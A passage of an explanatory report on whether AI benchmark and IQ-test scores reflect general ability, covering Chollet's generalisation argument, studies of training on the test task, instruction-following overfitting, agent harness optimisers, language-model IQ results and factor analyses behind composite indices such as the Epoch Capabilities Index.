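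IQ tests also rely on assumptions that people share. SciTechDaily gives an example from Claes Strannegård, whose group wrote programs for number series and for matrix puzzles. Asked what follows 1, 2, most people say 3, but repeating the series (1, 2, 1) or doubling (1, 2, 4) is just as correct mathematically. A program therefore has to pick the pattern people expect. No norm sample of machines exists either, so a program's IQ can only show where it would rank among people.

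In early trials of Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's own tests, some simple algorithms outscored people on a varied set of previously unknown, randomly generated tasks. They mention this result only briefly, but it is the most serious problem for the higher level. If the result holds, a system can do well without preparation for the specific tasks and still not be intelligent in any ordinary sense.

These are good reasons not to treat the higher level as proof of intelligence, but weaker reasons to ignore it. A system that passed a surprise test battery on its first attempt, with no routine for any of the question types, would have done something that a program that only selects a separate solver for each type can't do.

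### How specialised the programs were

The 2016 survey by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues covered about thirty programs, half of them published since 2011. Very few could handle more than one kind of test. One exception was gErl, a learning system that solved letter series, odd-one-out questions and Raven's matrices. Many developers had built part or even most of the solution into their programs.

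Many of the researchers wanted to understand how people solve a particular kind of problem, and a specialised model can be useful for that. But comparing its score with a person's can mislead. Strannegård's matrix program, for instance, scored an IQ of 100, according to SciTechDaily. A person with that score on a matrix test would probably do passably on a vocabulary test too, but a program that only solves matrices could not attempt one. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues consider such comparisons unfair, because people are general-purpose systems.

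They recommend that AI researchers use software that generates new problems and cover so many kinds of problem that writing a separate solver for each becomes impractical. They also suggest combining existing question types to create new ones.

Researchers still give human intelligence tests to machines. PsyPost describes a study in which Sherif Abdelkarim, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, and four colleagues gave AI systems tests of fluid intelligence. How unfamiliar the problems are to a system depends on how it was prepared. The AI researcher François Chollet has argued that training data can replace hand-written routines for each question type.

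### If minds consist of specialised parts too

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky argued that a mind consists of many small processes, none of them intelligent by itself. This suggests the objection, against everything above, that if people are collections of special-purpose parts and we still call them intelligent, we should also call a program intelligent once it has enough routines.

The usual answer is that the difference shows on tasks nobody prepared for. Hernández-Orallo even suggests defining AI as making machines that can do such tasks. Someone learning an unfamiliar card game can combine counting, memory and guesses about the other players into a strategy, and improve it over an evening. A big switch runs one routine for each question, and if none fits, a programmer has to write another.

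A big switch is limited because it can't combine its parts or make new ones, not because the parts are specialised. Minsky's theory gave a large role to processes that manage other processes, and treated learning new ways to manage existing skills as an important part of mental growth.

To answer questions that combine several types, a program with a separate solver for each question type would need a new solver for each combination. Ten types can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. A system that could pass the output of one solver to another might handle many of these combinations with the ten solvers it already has.

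Dowe and the philosopher Alan Hájek had already proposed, as Sanghi and Dowe recount, that a program that passes Turing's test should also have a compressed representation of the subject. A program with a separate solver for each question type grows with every type added, while one that has found what the types have in common can stay shorter. Checking this requires examining the program itself as well as its answers.

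Someone who only ever needs ten kinds of problem solved doesn't need a program with general ability. A program that identifies the kind of problem and runs one of ten good routines will work just as well.

It is also unclear how unfamiliar a task has to be. In the General Game Playing competition, which began in 2005, programs receive the rules of each game only when play starts, so developers can't write a separate routine for each game. But Hernández-Orallo thought that many of the programs that do well in the competition would fail at Atari video games. People also have limits, and evolution and schooling have prepared them for many tasks. Sanghi and Dowe remark that an intelligent extraterrestrial would probably struggle with an IQ test in English. Preparation is therefore a matter of degree, and a program with a separate solver for each question type is an extreme case.

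The answer also does not show that people have a single general mechanism that machines lack. Kyllonen notes that psychologists have tried to explain the correlations among human test scores by a general factor, by "bonds" (Thomson's overlapping small processes) or by a network. If the bonds or network explanation is right, general ability in people comes from specialised parts that many tasks share or that work together. A machine made of specialised parts might have general ability in the same way.

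## Buying subtest scores with training data

A developer can get the effect of a big switch by training one neural network on examples of every question type, instead of programming a routine for each. The training algorithm adjusts the network until its answers match the examples. Since the right answer depends on the type of question, the network also learns to tell the types apart. Adding an eleventh type takes more examples but no new code, and the developer doesn't need to know how to solve its questions.

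### Skill from a lookup table

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) describes two ways to "buy" skill at a known task. A developer can build knowledge of the task into the system, as in the IQ-test programs, or add training data. Either can raise the score as high as the developer likes without making the system better at anything else.

Chollet's example of gaining skill from data is a lookup table that stores every training question with its answer. Given a new question, the table finds the most similar stored question and returns the answer stored with it. Chollet argues that even this is enough to "solve" any task for which a developer can generate unlimited data, such as a video game.

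Suppose a table holds all 1,000 number series that start at a whole number from 1 to 100 and increase at each step by the same whole number between 1 and 10.

| Question | Closest stored series | Table's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 10, 13, 16 | 7, 10, 13, 16 | 19 | 19 |
| 7.1, 10.1, 13.1, 16.1 | 7, 10, 13, 16 | 19 | 19.1 |
| 1,000, 1,003, 1,006, 1,009 | 100, 110, 120, 130 | 140 | 1,012 |

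More entries would fix the last answer, but the table would still fail on numbers beyond the new entries. The similarity measure determines how much a question can differ from a stored one and still be answered correctly, and extra data doesn't change that measure. The developer could also add analogies and vocabulary questions to the same table. The closest entry would usually be the same type as the question, so a single matching step would replace both the keyword search and the separate routines.

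The table is least like a neural network in its measure of similarity, which is fixed, whereas a network learns its own from the data. More data could therefore help a network generalise further, but only experiments can show whether it does.

### What is new to the system and what is new to its developer

Chollet distinguishes two kinds of generalisation. System-centric generalisation is the ability to handle situations the system has not met before. Developer-aware generalisation also requires the situations to be new to the system's developer, which amounts to counting the developer as part of the system.

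Suppose a developer studies a published set of matrix puzzles, writes software that generates a million similar ones, and trains a network on them. A fresh puzzle from that software is new to the network but not to the developer, so solving it shows only system-centric generalisation. Chollet makes this criticism of CoinRun and Obstacle Tower, two video-game benchmarks that test a program on levels it has not played. Developers have the software that generates the levels, so they can produce as many as they want for training.

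Chollet applies the same argument to tests made of many tasks, such as GLUE and SuperGLUE, which contain language tasks, and the Arcade Learning Environment, which contains Atari games. Their designers wanted to measure something broader than skill at one task. But developers know all the tasks in advance and can prepare for each, so he thinks adding more tasks "does not produce a qualitatively different kind of evaluation". He still considers such benchmarks useful, but not as direct measures of generality.

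Adding tasks makes it harder to write a solver for each one, but it protects less against training on examples, which usually take less work to produce than solvers.

### Which of Chollet's judgements still hold

Chollet ranked AI systems by how broadly they generalise. Local generalisation means handling new examples of a known task. Broad generalisation means handling a whole category of tasks, including situations the developers did not foresee, without further human help. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new kinds of task. In 2019 he judged that deep-learning models had reached only the local level and compared them to his lookup table.

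One of his examples was OpenAI Five, which played the equivalent of 45,000 years of the video game Dota 2 and beat top players. Once OpenAI let the public play against it, non-champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. It had also learned only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of its more than 100 characters.

The comparison between language models and a lookup table is out of date. In an experiment described below, an agent (a model that acts through tools) running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 25 of 44 attempts at hard command-line tasks before anyone had tuned it for them. The tasks ranged from cryptography to bioinformatics, and a table of stored answers could not plausibly have done the same. Chollet's remark that the game-playing program AlphaZero had found no use outside board games is also out of date, because DeepMind has since adapted it to discover faster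 ways of multiplying matrices.

His complaint that these systems are brittle has held up better. *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability* (Levytam, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind has released a benchmark of simple questions to measure whether models answer consistently when the questions are repeated or slightly changed.

The argument about measurement applies however good the systems are. Chollet accepted that deep learning might one day generalise more strongly, but said that high skill alone could never show that it had. The command-line result can't show this on its own either, because its tasks came from a public benchmark and OpenAI may have trained GPT-5.5 on similar ones.

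### Giving every model the same preparation

To find out how much of a score comes from preparation, researchers can prepare every model equally and test again. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) did this with 56 language models in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about a test during training, such as mixing in question-and-answer data or choosing training text by its effect on benchmark scores. They distinguish this from contamination and don't regard it as malpractice.

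They used two benchmarks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on world knowledge, and GSM8K of mathematical problems that take several steps. The experiment had three stages:

1. They compared models trained before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report such practices. The comparison held constant the amount of computation spent on general training.
2. They trained every model further on the same material. For MMLU this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems.
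3. They tested all the models again.

The newer models' lead almost disappeared. Two further experiments, also in the table, reproduced the effect.

| Comparison | Gap before equal training (points) | Gap after (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models, MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Newer and older models, GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Older models with and without task training, MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Older models with and without task training, GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |
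| Newer and older models, ARC Challenge as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| Newer and older models, HellaSwag as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

In the second experiment, they trained some of the older models on the task but not the others. This created a gap much like the one between older and newer models, and training both groups equally removed it.

The third experiment changed only the format of the questions. ARC Challenge (grade-school questions, unrelated to Chollet's puzzle benchmark of the same name) and HellaSwag (common sense) don't normally list the answer options. Instead, the tester checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. In that format the newer models had no significant lead. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the four options, a lead of more than 11 points appeared. When they removed the options from MMLU,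 the lead shrank from 6.8 points to 0.8. The newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions but did not have noticeably more knowledge.

This narrow skill helps on more than one subtest. The material that prepared models for MMLU also closed the gaps on ARC Challenge and HellaSwag. Skill with the multiple-choice format alone could therefore raise every subtest score in a composite of multiple-choice benchmarks. An even rise across all the subtests is better evidence of general ability than a rise on four of them, but it doesn't prove that general ability has improved.

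The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because a model trained on 600,000 mathematics problems may learn some mathematics and also become familiar with the test. If so, equal training removed both a difference in preparation and a real difference in skill between the generations.

Larger training runs still produced better models, and task preparation doesn't account for that improvement. After the models received equal task preparation, a statistical model based on computation explained 99% of the variation in MMLU scores, up from 94%. The study compared models at equal computation, and developers have kept increasing computation, so its results don't show that models had stopped improving.

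Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't want to ban training on the test task, and they think nobody could enforce a ban. They compare the situation to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, at an altitude of 2,340 metres, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers responded by letting everyone train at altitude.

### Do reasoning models reason better?

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, extended the method to models fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour. They trained each model first on one question with a known answer, then on the benchmark's own questions without the answers, rewarding the model whenever its answer matched the majority of its own attempts.

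Fine-tuned versions of one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, initially scored an average of 27 points higher than the original. After the original and the fine-tuned versions had all gone through this preparation, the gap almost disappeared. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task.

The models were trained on half of a benchmark and tested on the other half to check that they were not just fitting the particular questions. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same. But this doesn't settle what the models learned from the preparation. Practice on hard mathematics problems may have given the original model some of the reasoning skill that the fine-tuned versions had already acquired. Anyone who uses the original model without that practice still gets the weaker results.

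One fine-tuned model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept its lead. Its developers had trained it on the output of a stronger model, and Wang and Heckel suggest that this improves reasoning in a way that still shows after all models get the same preparation. A lack of preparation can also make a score understate what a model can do. Wang and Heckel report that models did badly at first on a benchmark of clinical diagnosis because the format was unfamiliar, but were about as accurate as doctors after the same kind of practice.

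### Familiar and unfamiliar instructions

Another way to check a trained skill is to keep the type of task and change the details. IFEval, a popular benchmark, tests whether a model follows precise instructions about its output, such as a maximum number of sentences. It has only 25 kinds of instruction, and a short program can check each one. By 2025 even some very small models scored over 80%.

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, built a second benchmark, IFBench, with 58 new kinds of instruction. One asks for twice as many statements as questions, and another asks for every Nth word to be in French. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%.

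Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval, meaning that they had learned to follow its particular instructions rather than instructions in general. The gap between the two scores isn't enough to show this, because the new instructions were also meant to be harder. For example, keeping count of every Nth word while writing is difficult for people too.

The researchers wrote 29 more kinds of instruction for training, called IFTrain, which did not overlap with either benchmark. They trained Tülu, an 8-billion-parameter model, on the IFTrain and IFEval instructions together, rewarding it whenever it followed them. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2, and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6. The model had never been trained on IFBench's instructions, so a good deal of the skill transferred to new ones.

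Outside instruction-following, the same training lowered scores by 1 to 2 points on GSM8K and MMLU, and from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval 2, which rates the overall quality of answers. The model had learned to put the instruction ahead of the task. In one example from the experiments, a model was given a mathematics problem about a flower shop and a list of words to include. It repeated the listed words over and over and did no mathematics.

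Adding a reward for general quality reversed most of this decline, bringing the AlpacaEval score back up to 31.6. But the IFBench score fell to 30, erasing most of the gain on new instructions.

### Training material modelled on a benchmark

Pyatkin and colleagues published IFBench alongside IFTrain, which contains similar instructions. Developers could then use IFTrain to prepare models for IFBench, so a benchmark that was new to everyone when it appeared could quickly lose its novelty. Artificial Analysis now lists IFBench among its additional evaluations, outside the Intelligence Index.

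*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) measured how training on IFTrain affects scores on other tests of the same ability. It compared IFTrain with the paper's own training material, LIFT-Train, in which a model drafts a document to detailed specifications and is also rewarded for the document's content. Both runs started from the same 7-billion-parameter model. The table shows the change in points on five benchmarks.

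| Benchmark | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | +5.2 | +1.1 |
| IFBench | +16.0 | +0.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | +2.8 | +39.9 |
| AdvancedIF | −1.8 | +0.9 |
| ComplexBench | −0.8 | +0.3 |

All five benchmarks are supposed to measure how well a model follows instructions. IFTrain resembles IFEval and IFBench, LIFT-Train comes from the same software as LIFT-Bench, and neither resembles the other two benchmarks. Each kind of training produced large gains on the benchmarks it matched and almost none on the others. An equally weighted average of the five would rise by 8.6 points after LIFT-Train, and 93% of that rise would come from LIFT-Bench.

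Goldstein and colleagues emphasise that IFTrain made the outside scores worse while LIFT-Train improved them. These differences are weak evidence because they are under 2 points and come from one small model. The change in answer length is more convincing. During training on IFTrain, the typical answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5 while the reward rose to its maximum.

Developers who build such material often check it for copied test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. The benchmarks included Terminal-Bench and AutomationBench, versions of which are now in the Intelligence Index. A model trained on material that passes such a check may still have practised the same type of task at length.

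Training data can also contain reworded versions of test questions. *Soft contamination* calls their effect "shallow generalization" because training on them can also help a model answer other questions of the same type.

### Tuning an agent to twelve tasks

A developer can also tune a system without changing the model. An agent's behaviour depends partly on its harness, which is the written instructions, tools and code around the model. Software called an agent optimiser edits the harness, tests the result and keeps the changes that raise the score.

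In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) tested three optimisers on an agent running on GPT-5.5. Each optimiser could run the agent 200 times on 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. The researchers then added 10 new tasks and tested the agents on all 22, with two attempts at each. The last column below is derived from the other two.

| Agent | Original 12 tasks | All 22 tasks | The 10 new tasks |
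|---|---|---|---|
| Not optimised | 62.5% | 56.8% | 50% |
| GEPA | 70.8% | 54.5% | 35% |
| Meta Harness | 66.6% | 68.2% | 70% |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 72.7% | 65% |

GEPA improved the agent on the tasks it was trained on and seems to have made it worse on new ones. This may be because the instructions GEPA wrote grew from 5 lines to 103 and were arranged as lessons for individual named tasks, in effect a big switch statement in English. When GEPA was trained on all 22 tasks, the score recovered to 72.7% and the instructions grew to 195 lines.

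The other two optimisers made more general changes. Meta Harness improved how the agent detects that a command has finished and how it handles badly formed tool calls. RELAI-VCL added checks that the agent runs before it declares a task complete. RELAI-VCL also rejects any change that breaks something the agent could already do. Both resulting agents did better than the original on tasks they had not practised.

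The numbers are too small to rank the optimisers. On the new tasks, GEPA's agent succeeded in 7 of 20 attempts and the original in 10, a difference that chance could easily produce. Wang and colleagues also work for RELAI, whose product came out on top overall, although on the new tasks alone it had 13 successes and Meta Harness had 14. The contents of the harnesses are stronger evidence than the scores, because anyone can read GEPA's instructions and see that they are about particular tasks.

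### Language models' IQ scores

Maxim Lott's website TrackingAI gives language models two IQ tests, one that Mensa Norway has published online and a set of questions that Lott has never published. If models had only memorised answers, they should do much worse on the unpublished questions.

The Deep Dive's *OpenAI's Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* reported that OpenAI's o1 answered 25 of the 35 published questions correctly and kept its lead over other models on the unpublished ones. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reported that o1's successor, o3, scored 136 on the published test in April 2025 but only 116 on the unpublished one.

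Scores have risen since then. GPT-5.2 Pro reached 147 on the published test, according to Analytics Vidhya's *IQ of AI*. The newest results for the unpublished test are from July 2026. The Taiwanese news report *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (ETtoday, 2026) gives 136 for several versions of GPT-5.6, 130 for Claude 5 Fable, and about 117 to 123 for GPT-5.6 Luna Max and Claude 4.8 Opus.

The 20-point gap for o3 is more than three times what people gain by retaking an identical test. Some of it probably came from contamination, since the published questions have been online for years. But the unpublished test may also be harder, and no group of people seems to have taken both tests to check that their scales match.

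The best score on Lott's unpublished questions rose from at least 116 to 136 in 15 months. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the rise, although Lott has to show the questions to the companies' models to test them. Training on similar puzzles could still have contributed. 凤凰网's *GPT-5.6智商首破130天才线！比99%人类聪明* (2026) points out that the test mainly measures abstract pattern recognition and logical reasoning, and a developer can generate any number of practice puzzles of that kind without seeing Lott's.

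The number is also more like a single subtest score than a Wechsler IQ. The same models can write software and answer questions about documents, but the evidence for that comes from other tests.

### How far trained skills transfer

Narrow training sometimes improves performance on tasks it didn't cover. How much it helps seems to depend on how similar those tasks are to the training material.

Changing only the numbers in an instruction can lower a model's score. Pyatkin and colleagues trained models on many kinds of instruction and tested them with numbers from a different range. In one case, the training limits were 20 to 40 sentences and the test limits were 1 to 20. These models did worse than models trained on the tested range, much as the lookup table failed on large numbers. Training on a range wider than the tested one worked as well as training on the tested range, and often better.

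Goldstein and colleagues measured transfer between two formats, one where each instruction applies to a section of a document and one where it applies to the whole answer. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on one format at a time and compared it with a model trained on both. Training only on sections gave about two-thirds of the possible gain on whole answers, while training only on whole answers gave just under half of that possible on sections.

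Training gains mostly transfer less well between different kinds of task. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) covers models trained to make decisions, such as routing bank customers' enquiries to the right category. Training raised a very small model's accuracy at that task from 22.2% to 60.5%. But the gains were limited to the domains covered in training, and scores on two general knowledge tests hardly changed.

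*TL-Training* (2024) reports a modest exception. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model only to use software tools, and it also became slightly better at mathematics and programming. They suggest that learning to use tools improved its reasoning. However, the model was originally built for programming, so the untrained tasks were not very different from what it was designed to do.

In Pyatkin and colleagues' experiments, models generalised better to new instructions when they had practised more kinds of instruction and had to obey several at once. This result allows a more optimistic view of benchmark training than Chollet's comparison to a lookup table. If a developer trains on enough different subtests, one shared skill may be easier for the network to learn than a separate skill for each. If that happens, models that do well on one benchmark should also tend to do well on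 others that their developers did not prepare for.

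## Whether AI benchmark scores share a general factor

AI models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, including benchmarks on different material. *Benchmark correlations*, by the research group Epoch AI, compares how different benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks is .73. It is .79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two tests of mathematics, and .68 for benchmarks of different kinds.

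The correlations between models' scores on different benchmarks are the strongest evidence that composite scores for AI measure something general. If developers trained each model for only one or two subtests, we would not expect models that score high in mathematics to also score high in coding. But developers could also produce these correlations by working on every benchmark at once.

### From a table of scores to a general factor

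The analysis starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The usual method, principal component analysis, has five steps:

1. Put every column on the same scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. Calculate the correlation between each pair of columns.
3. Find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This sum is the first principal component.
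4. Among the weighted sums that are uncorrelated with the first, find the one that varies most. Continue until there are as many components as benchmarks.
5. Repeat the analysis on random numbers in a table of the same shape, and keep only the components that are larger than their random counterparts. Statisticians call this check parallel analysis.

Each component accounts for a share of the total variance. If all the benchmarks correlate equally with one another, the first component's share is:

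share = (1 + (number of benchmarks − 1) × correlation) / number of benchmarks

With twelve benchmarks and a correlation of .73 between them, the first component accounts for 75% of the variance. With no correlation, it would account for one twelfth, or 8%. A large first component therefore summarizes the correlations and adds no further evidence.

Factor analysis, the method Spearman devised, models only the variance that the benchmarks share and leaves out what is specific to each. Some studies of AI models use factor analysis and others use another method, so their percentages are only roughly comparable.

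### General capability and "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written after Google released Gemini 3, applies principal component analysis to the benchmark scores used in the group's composite, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index then had 39 benchmarks. The analysis included only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores.

The first component accounted for about half the variance. The twelve benchmarks with the largest weights on it include science questions, programming, mathematics and games. Their weights are all positive and fairly even, from 0.19 to 0.30, so a model's score on this component is close to a plain average of its benchmark scores.

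The second component was only about as large as the biggest that chance would be likely to produce. These benchmarks carry most of its weight:

| Benchmark | What the model does | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Does office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operates a desktop computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operates a desktop computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Builds factories in a video game | 0.33 |
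| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solves research-level mathematics problems | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicts from a picture where a ball will land | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Answers questions about videos | −0.35 |

A model scores high on this component if it is better at tasks that use tools, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than its general level would predict. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Claude Opus 4. The five lowest, including GPT-5, were all from OpenAI. A colleague of the analyst looked at the weights and said "it's Claude", which gave the component its name.

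Epoch AI thinks Anthropic probably made its models this way on purpose. The company focused on coding agents, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics without separate investment. If a single ability determined every score, a developer's priorities could not have affected some scores more than others.

The evidence for the second component is weak, though. Its size is borderline, and the analyst had to fill gaps in the table with estimates from the five most similar models, which may have made the models look more alike than they are. The models are also from 2024 and 2025, and Anthropic's current ones may not have the same strengths and weaknesses.

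### Other factor analyses of language models

Other researchers have looked for common factors since 2023. Two early studies are *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) and *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023). Newer ones include *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) and *AGC-Bench* (2026), which covers only creative tasks.

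| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82% by three factors together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% by one factor |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% by one factor |
| Zhu | 96, counting different settings of a model separately | 12 | 79% by one component |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 areas of creativity | 81.5% by one factor |

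Burnell and colleagues concluded that the capabilities of language models are "not monolithic". They interpreted their three factors as comprehension, reasoning, and language modelling (predicting the next word). Models tuned to follow instructions tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of .44) but lower on language modelling (−.50). However, the study had few language models for so many tasks, and the three-factor model fitted the data poorly.

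Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from the Hugging Face website and removed about 85% because they were too similar to others. Among the remaining models, scores on different tests had an average correlation of .73, compared with .45 to .50 for human mental tests. The general factor was also stronger than in people, where it usually explains 40 to 50% of the variance. Some of this difference arises because the AI tests are long and the models don't get tired, so the scores contain less error. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to .63.

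Nine of the twelve tests came from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, so some of the common factor may be skill with that one format. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues later found that preparation explained most of the newer models' lead on MMLU. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the factor represents intelligence or only "artificial general achievement".

Kearns (2026) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that Ruan and colleagues (2024) used principal components to reduce each model's benchmark scores to a few numbers, from which they predicted its performance on new tasks. Kearns objects that the main component is largely a stand-in for the model's size. According to Zhu, Kearns found that adjusting for size lowered the average correlation between tests on a leaderboard of open models from .64 to .48. Size therefore explains a good part of the correlations,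 but far from all of them.

Companies rarely publish the sizes of their leading models, so Zhu used release dates instead. The data came from Artificial Analysis's leaderboard on 6 July 2026, and Zhu fixed the hypotheses before the analysis. Release date accounted for about half of the differences between models on the main factor. Adjusting every benchmark for date reduced that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. With so few models, though, the true reduction could be anywhere from zero to more than 30 percentage points.

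Comparing models released over many years inflates the correlations between benchmarks. Among children aged 4 to 14, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Similarly, Epoch AI warns that almost any benchmark will rank a model from 2019 below one from 2025. Among models released within a few months of each other, rankings may differ much more from one benchmark to another.

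The number of factors also depends on the statistical rule for counting them. Zhu cites a 2026 study by Maimon and colleagues that found eight factors across 60 models and 44 benchmarks, using a more permissive rule than parallel analysis. A strong common factor also isn't necessarily the most general one. The creativity factor in *AGC-Bench* still explained 76.8% of the variance after general capability was controlled for, which suggests that creative tasks have something in common beyond general capability.

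### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a published score based on the idea of a common factor. It combines 41 benchmarks into one scale of general capability, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) and resembles the one examiners use to compare students who sat different exams.

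A plain average would not work, because few models have taken all the same benchmarks, and a score of 60% means little without knowing how hard the test was. Epoch AI's *Methodology* instead gives each model a capability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. The expected score is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the expected score rises with capability. WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, Chollet's puzzle benchmark, both have a difficulty of 145.4 but very different slopes.

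| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Capability points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by searching for values that reproduce the known scores. It uses no information about release dates, companies or computing power. It includes a model only if the model has at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because it is hard to tell from a score near 0% or 100% how far the model is above or below the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch then rescales the capabilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

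The formula's main assumption is that one number per model is enough. If a model is excellent at mathematics and poor at vision, the formula can only give it a score somewhere in between and treat both deviations from that score as noise. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field.

The assumption is a good approximation, since Epoch AI found that a model's position on the index predicts its individual benchmark scores well. But the formula contains no information about why a model's scores are high. A developer who succeeded in training separately for all 41 benchmarks would get the same rise in "capability" as one who made a model better at everything.

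### Two explanations for the same correlations

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well models do on tasks that seem unrelated, so developers can't improve a model at one task without improving it at all of them. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and work on one doesn't help with the others. Developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all.

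Suppose three developers spend $10 million, $20 million and $30 million respectively on each of three benchmarks. In the contingent world, scores start at 20, and each million dollars adds one point to the benchmark it was spent on and nothing to the others. In the deep world, the same spending raises a single ability enough to produce the same three scores. The last two columns show how the models would do on a secret task nobody had prepared for.

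| Spending per benchmark | Mathematics | Coding | Vision | Secret task, contingent world | Secret task, deep world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 30 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| $20 million | 40 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| $30 million | 50 | 50 | 50 | 20 | 50 |

The three public benchmarks correlate perfectly in both worlds, and the first principal component accounts for all of their variance. The two worlds can be distinguished only by results on the secret task.

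Real scores are less tidy but have the same problem. Two benchmarks that each have a g-loading of 0.85, and nothing else in common, correlate at .72, close to what Epoch found. The correlation would be the same if the shared factor were the money spent on each benchmark instead of g, with the same loadings.

Thomson's similar objection to Spearman made no difference to forecasts about people who hadn't trained. The objection matters more for AI because, if the correlations between benchmarks are contingent, they predict performance on a new task only if developers have put as much effort into it as into the old ones.

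Zhu left out one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. For four benchmarks of paid or practical work, the plain average of the others accounted for 77% of the variance. Using three factors instead raised this to 81%, but the average did better under other prediction methods. The average predicted remarkably well, but this success is limited as evidence because each benchmark was left out only of the calculation. Developers knew about it and could have prepared for it along with the rest.

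Adjusting for a model's size or release date doesn't settle the question either. Newer models have usually had both more general training and more preparation for particular benchmarks, so the adjustment removes some of the effect of both, including, as Zhu points out, real progress. Any remaining correlation could reflect differences in ability or budget between companies that release models at the same time.

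Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world and companies' heavy spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence, though it adds that such training might generalise well. The history of AI has examples of both worlds. AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then beat programs built for particular language tasks.

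Both explanations may also be partly right, with some abilities shared by many tasks and others that developers must work on separately. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) still treats the question as open. One candidate for a deeper factor is the length of reasoning that a model can keep coherent. The index was also closely related to the length of task that models can complete, as measured by the research organisation METR, until models became too capable for that measure. But developers have also been working on longer tasks, so this correlation has the same two possible explanations as the others.

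AI could keep improving in the contingent world. Epoch AI doubts that there is any limit in principle to how many kinds of task developers can cover in training. But developers would have to pay for every improvement on every benchmark, and a composite score would poorly predict performance on any task they had left out of training.

### Results on unfamiliar tasks

Epoch AI proposes telling the two possibilities apart by finding an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether it correlates with the general capability component. In this report's terms, that benchmark would be a held-out subtest. However, outsiders don't know what models saw in training, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. The well-known examples of unusual tasks are also a biased sample, because benchmarks on which the best models do badly attract more attention.

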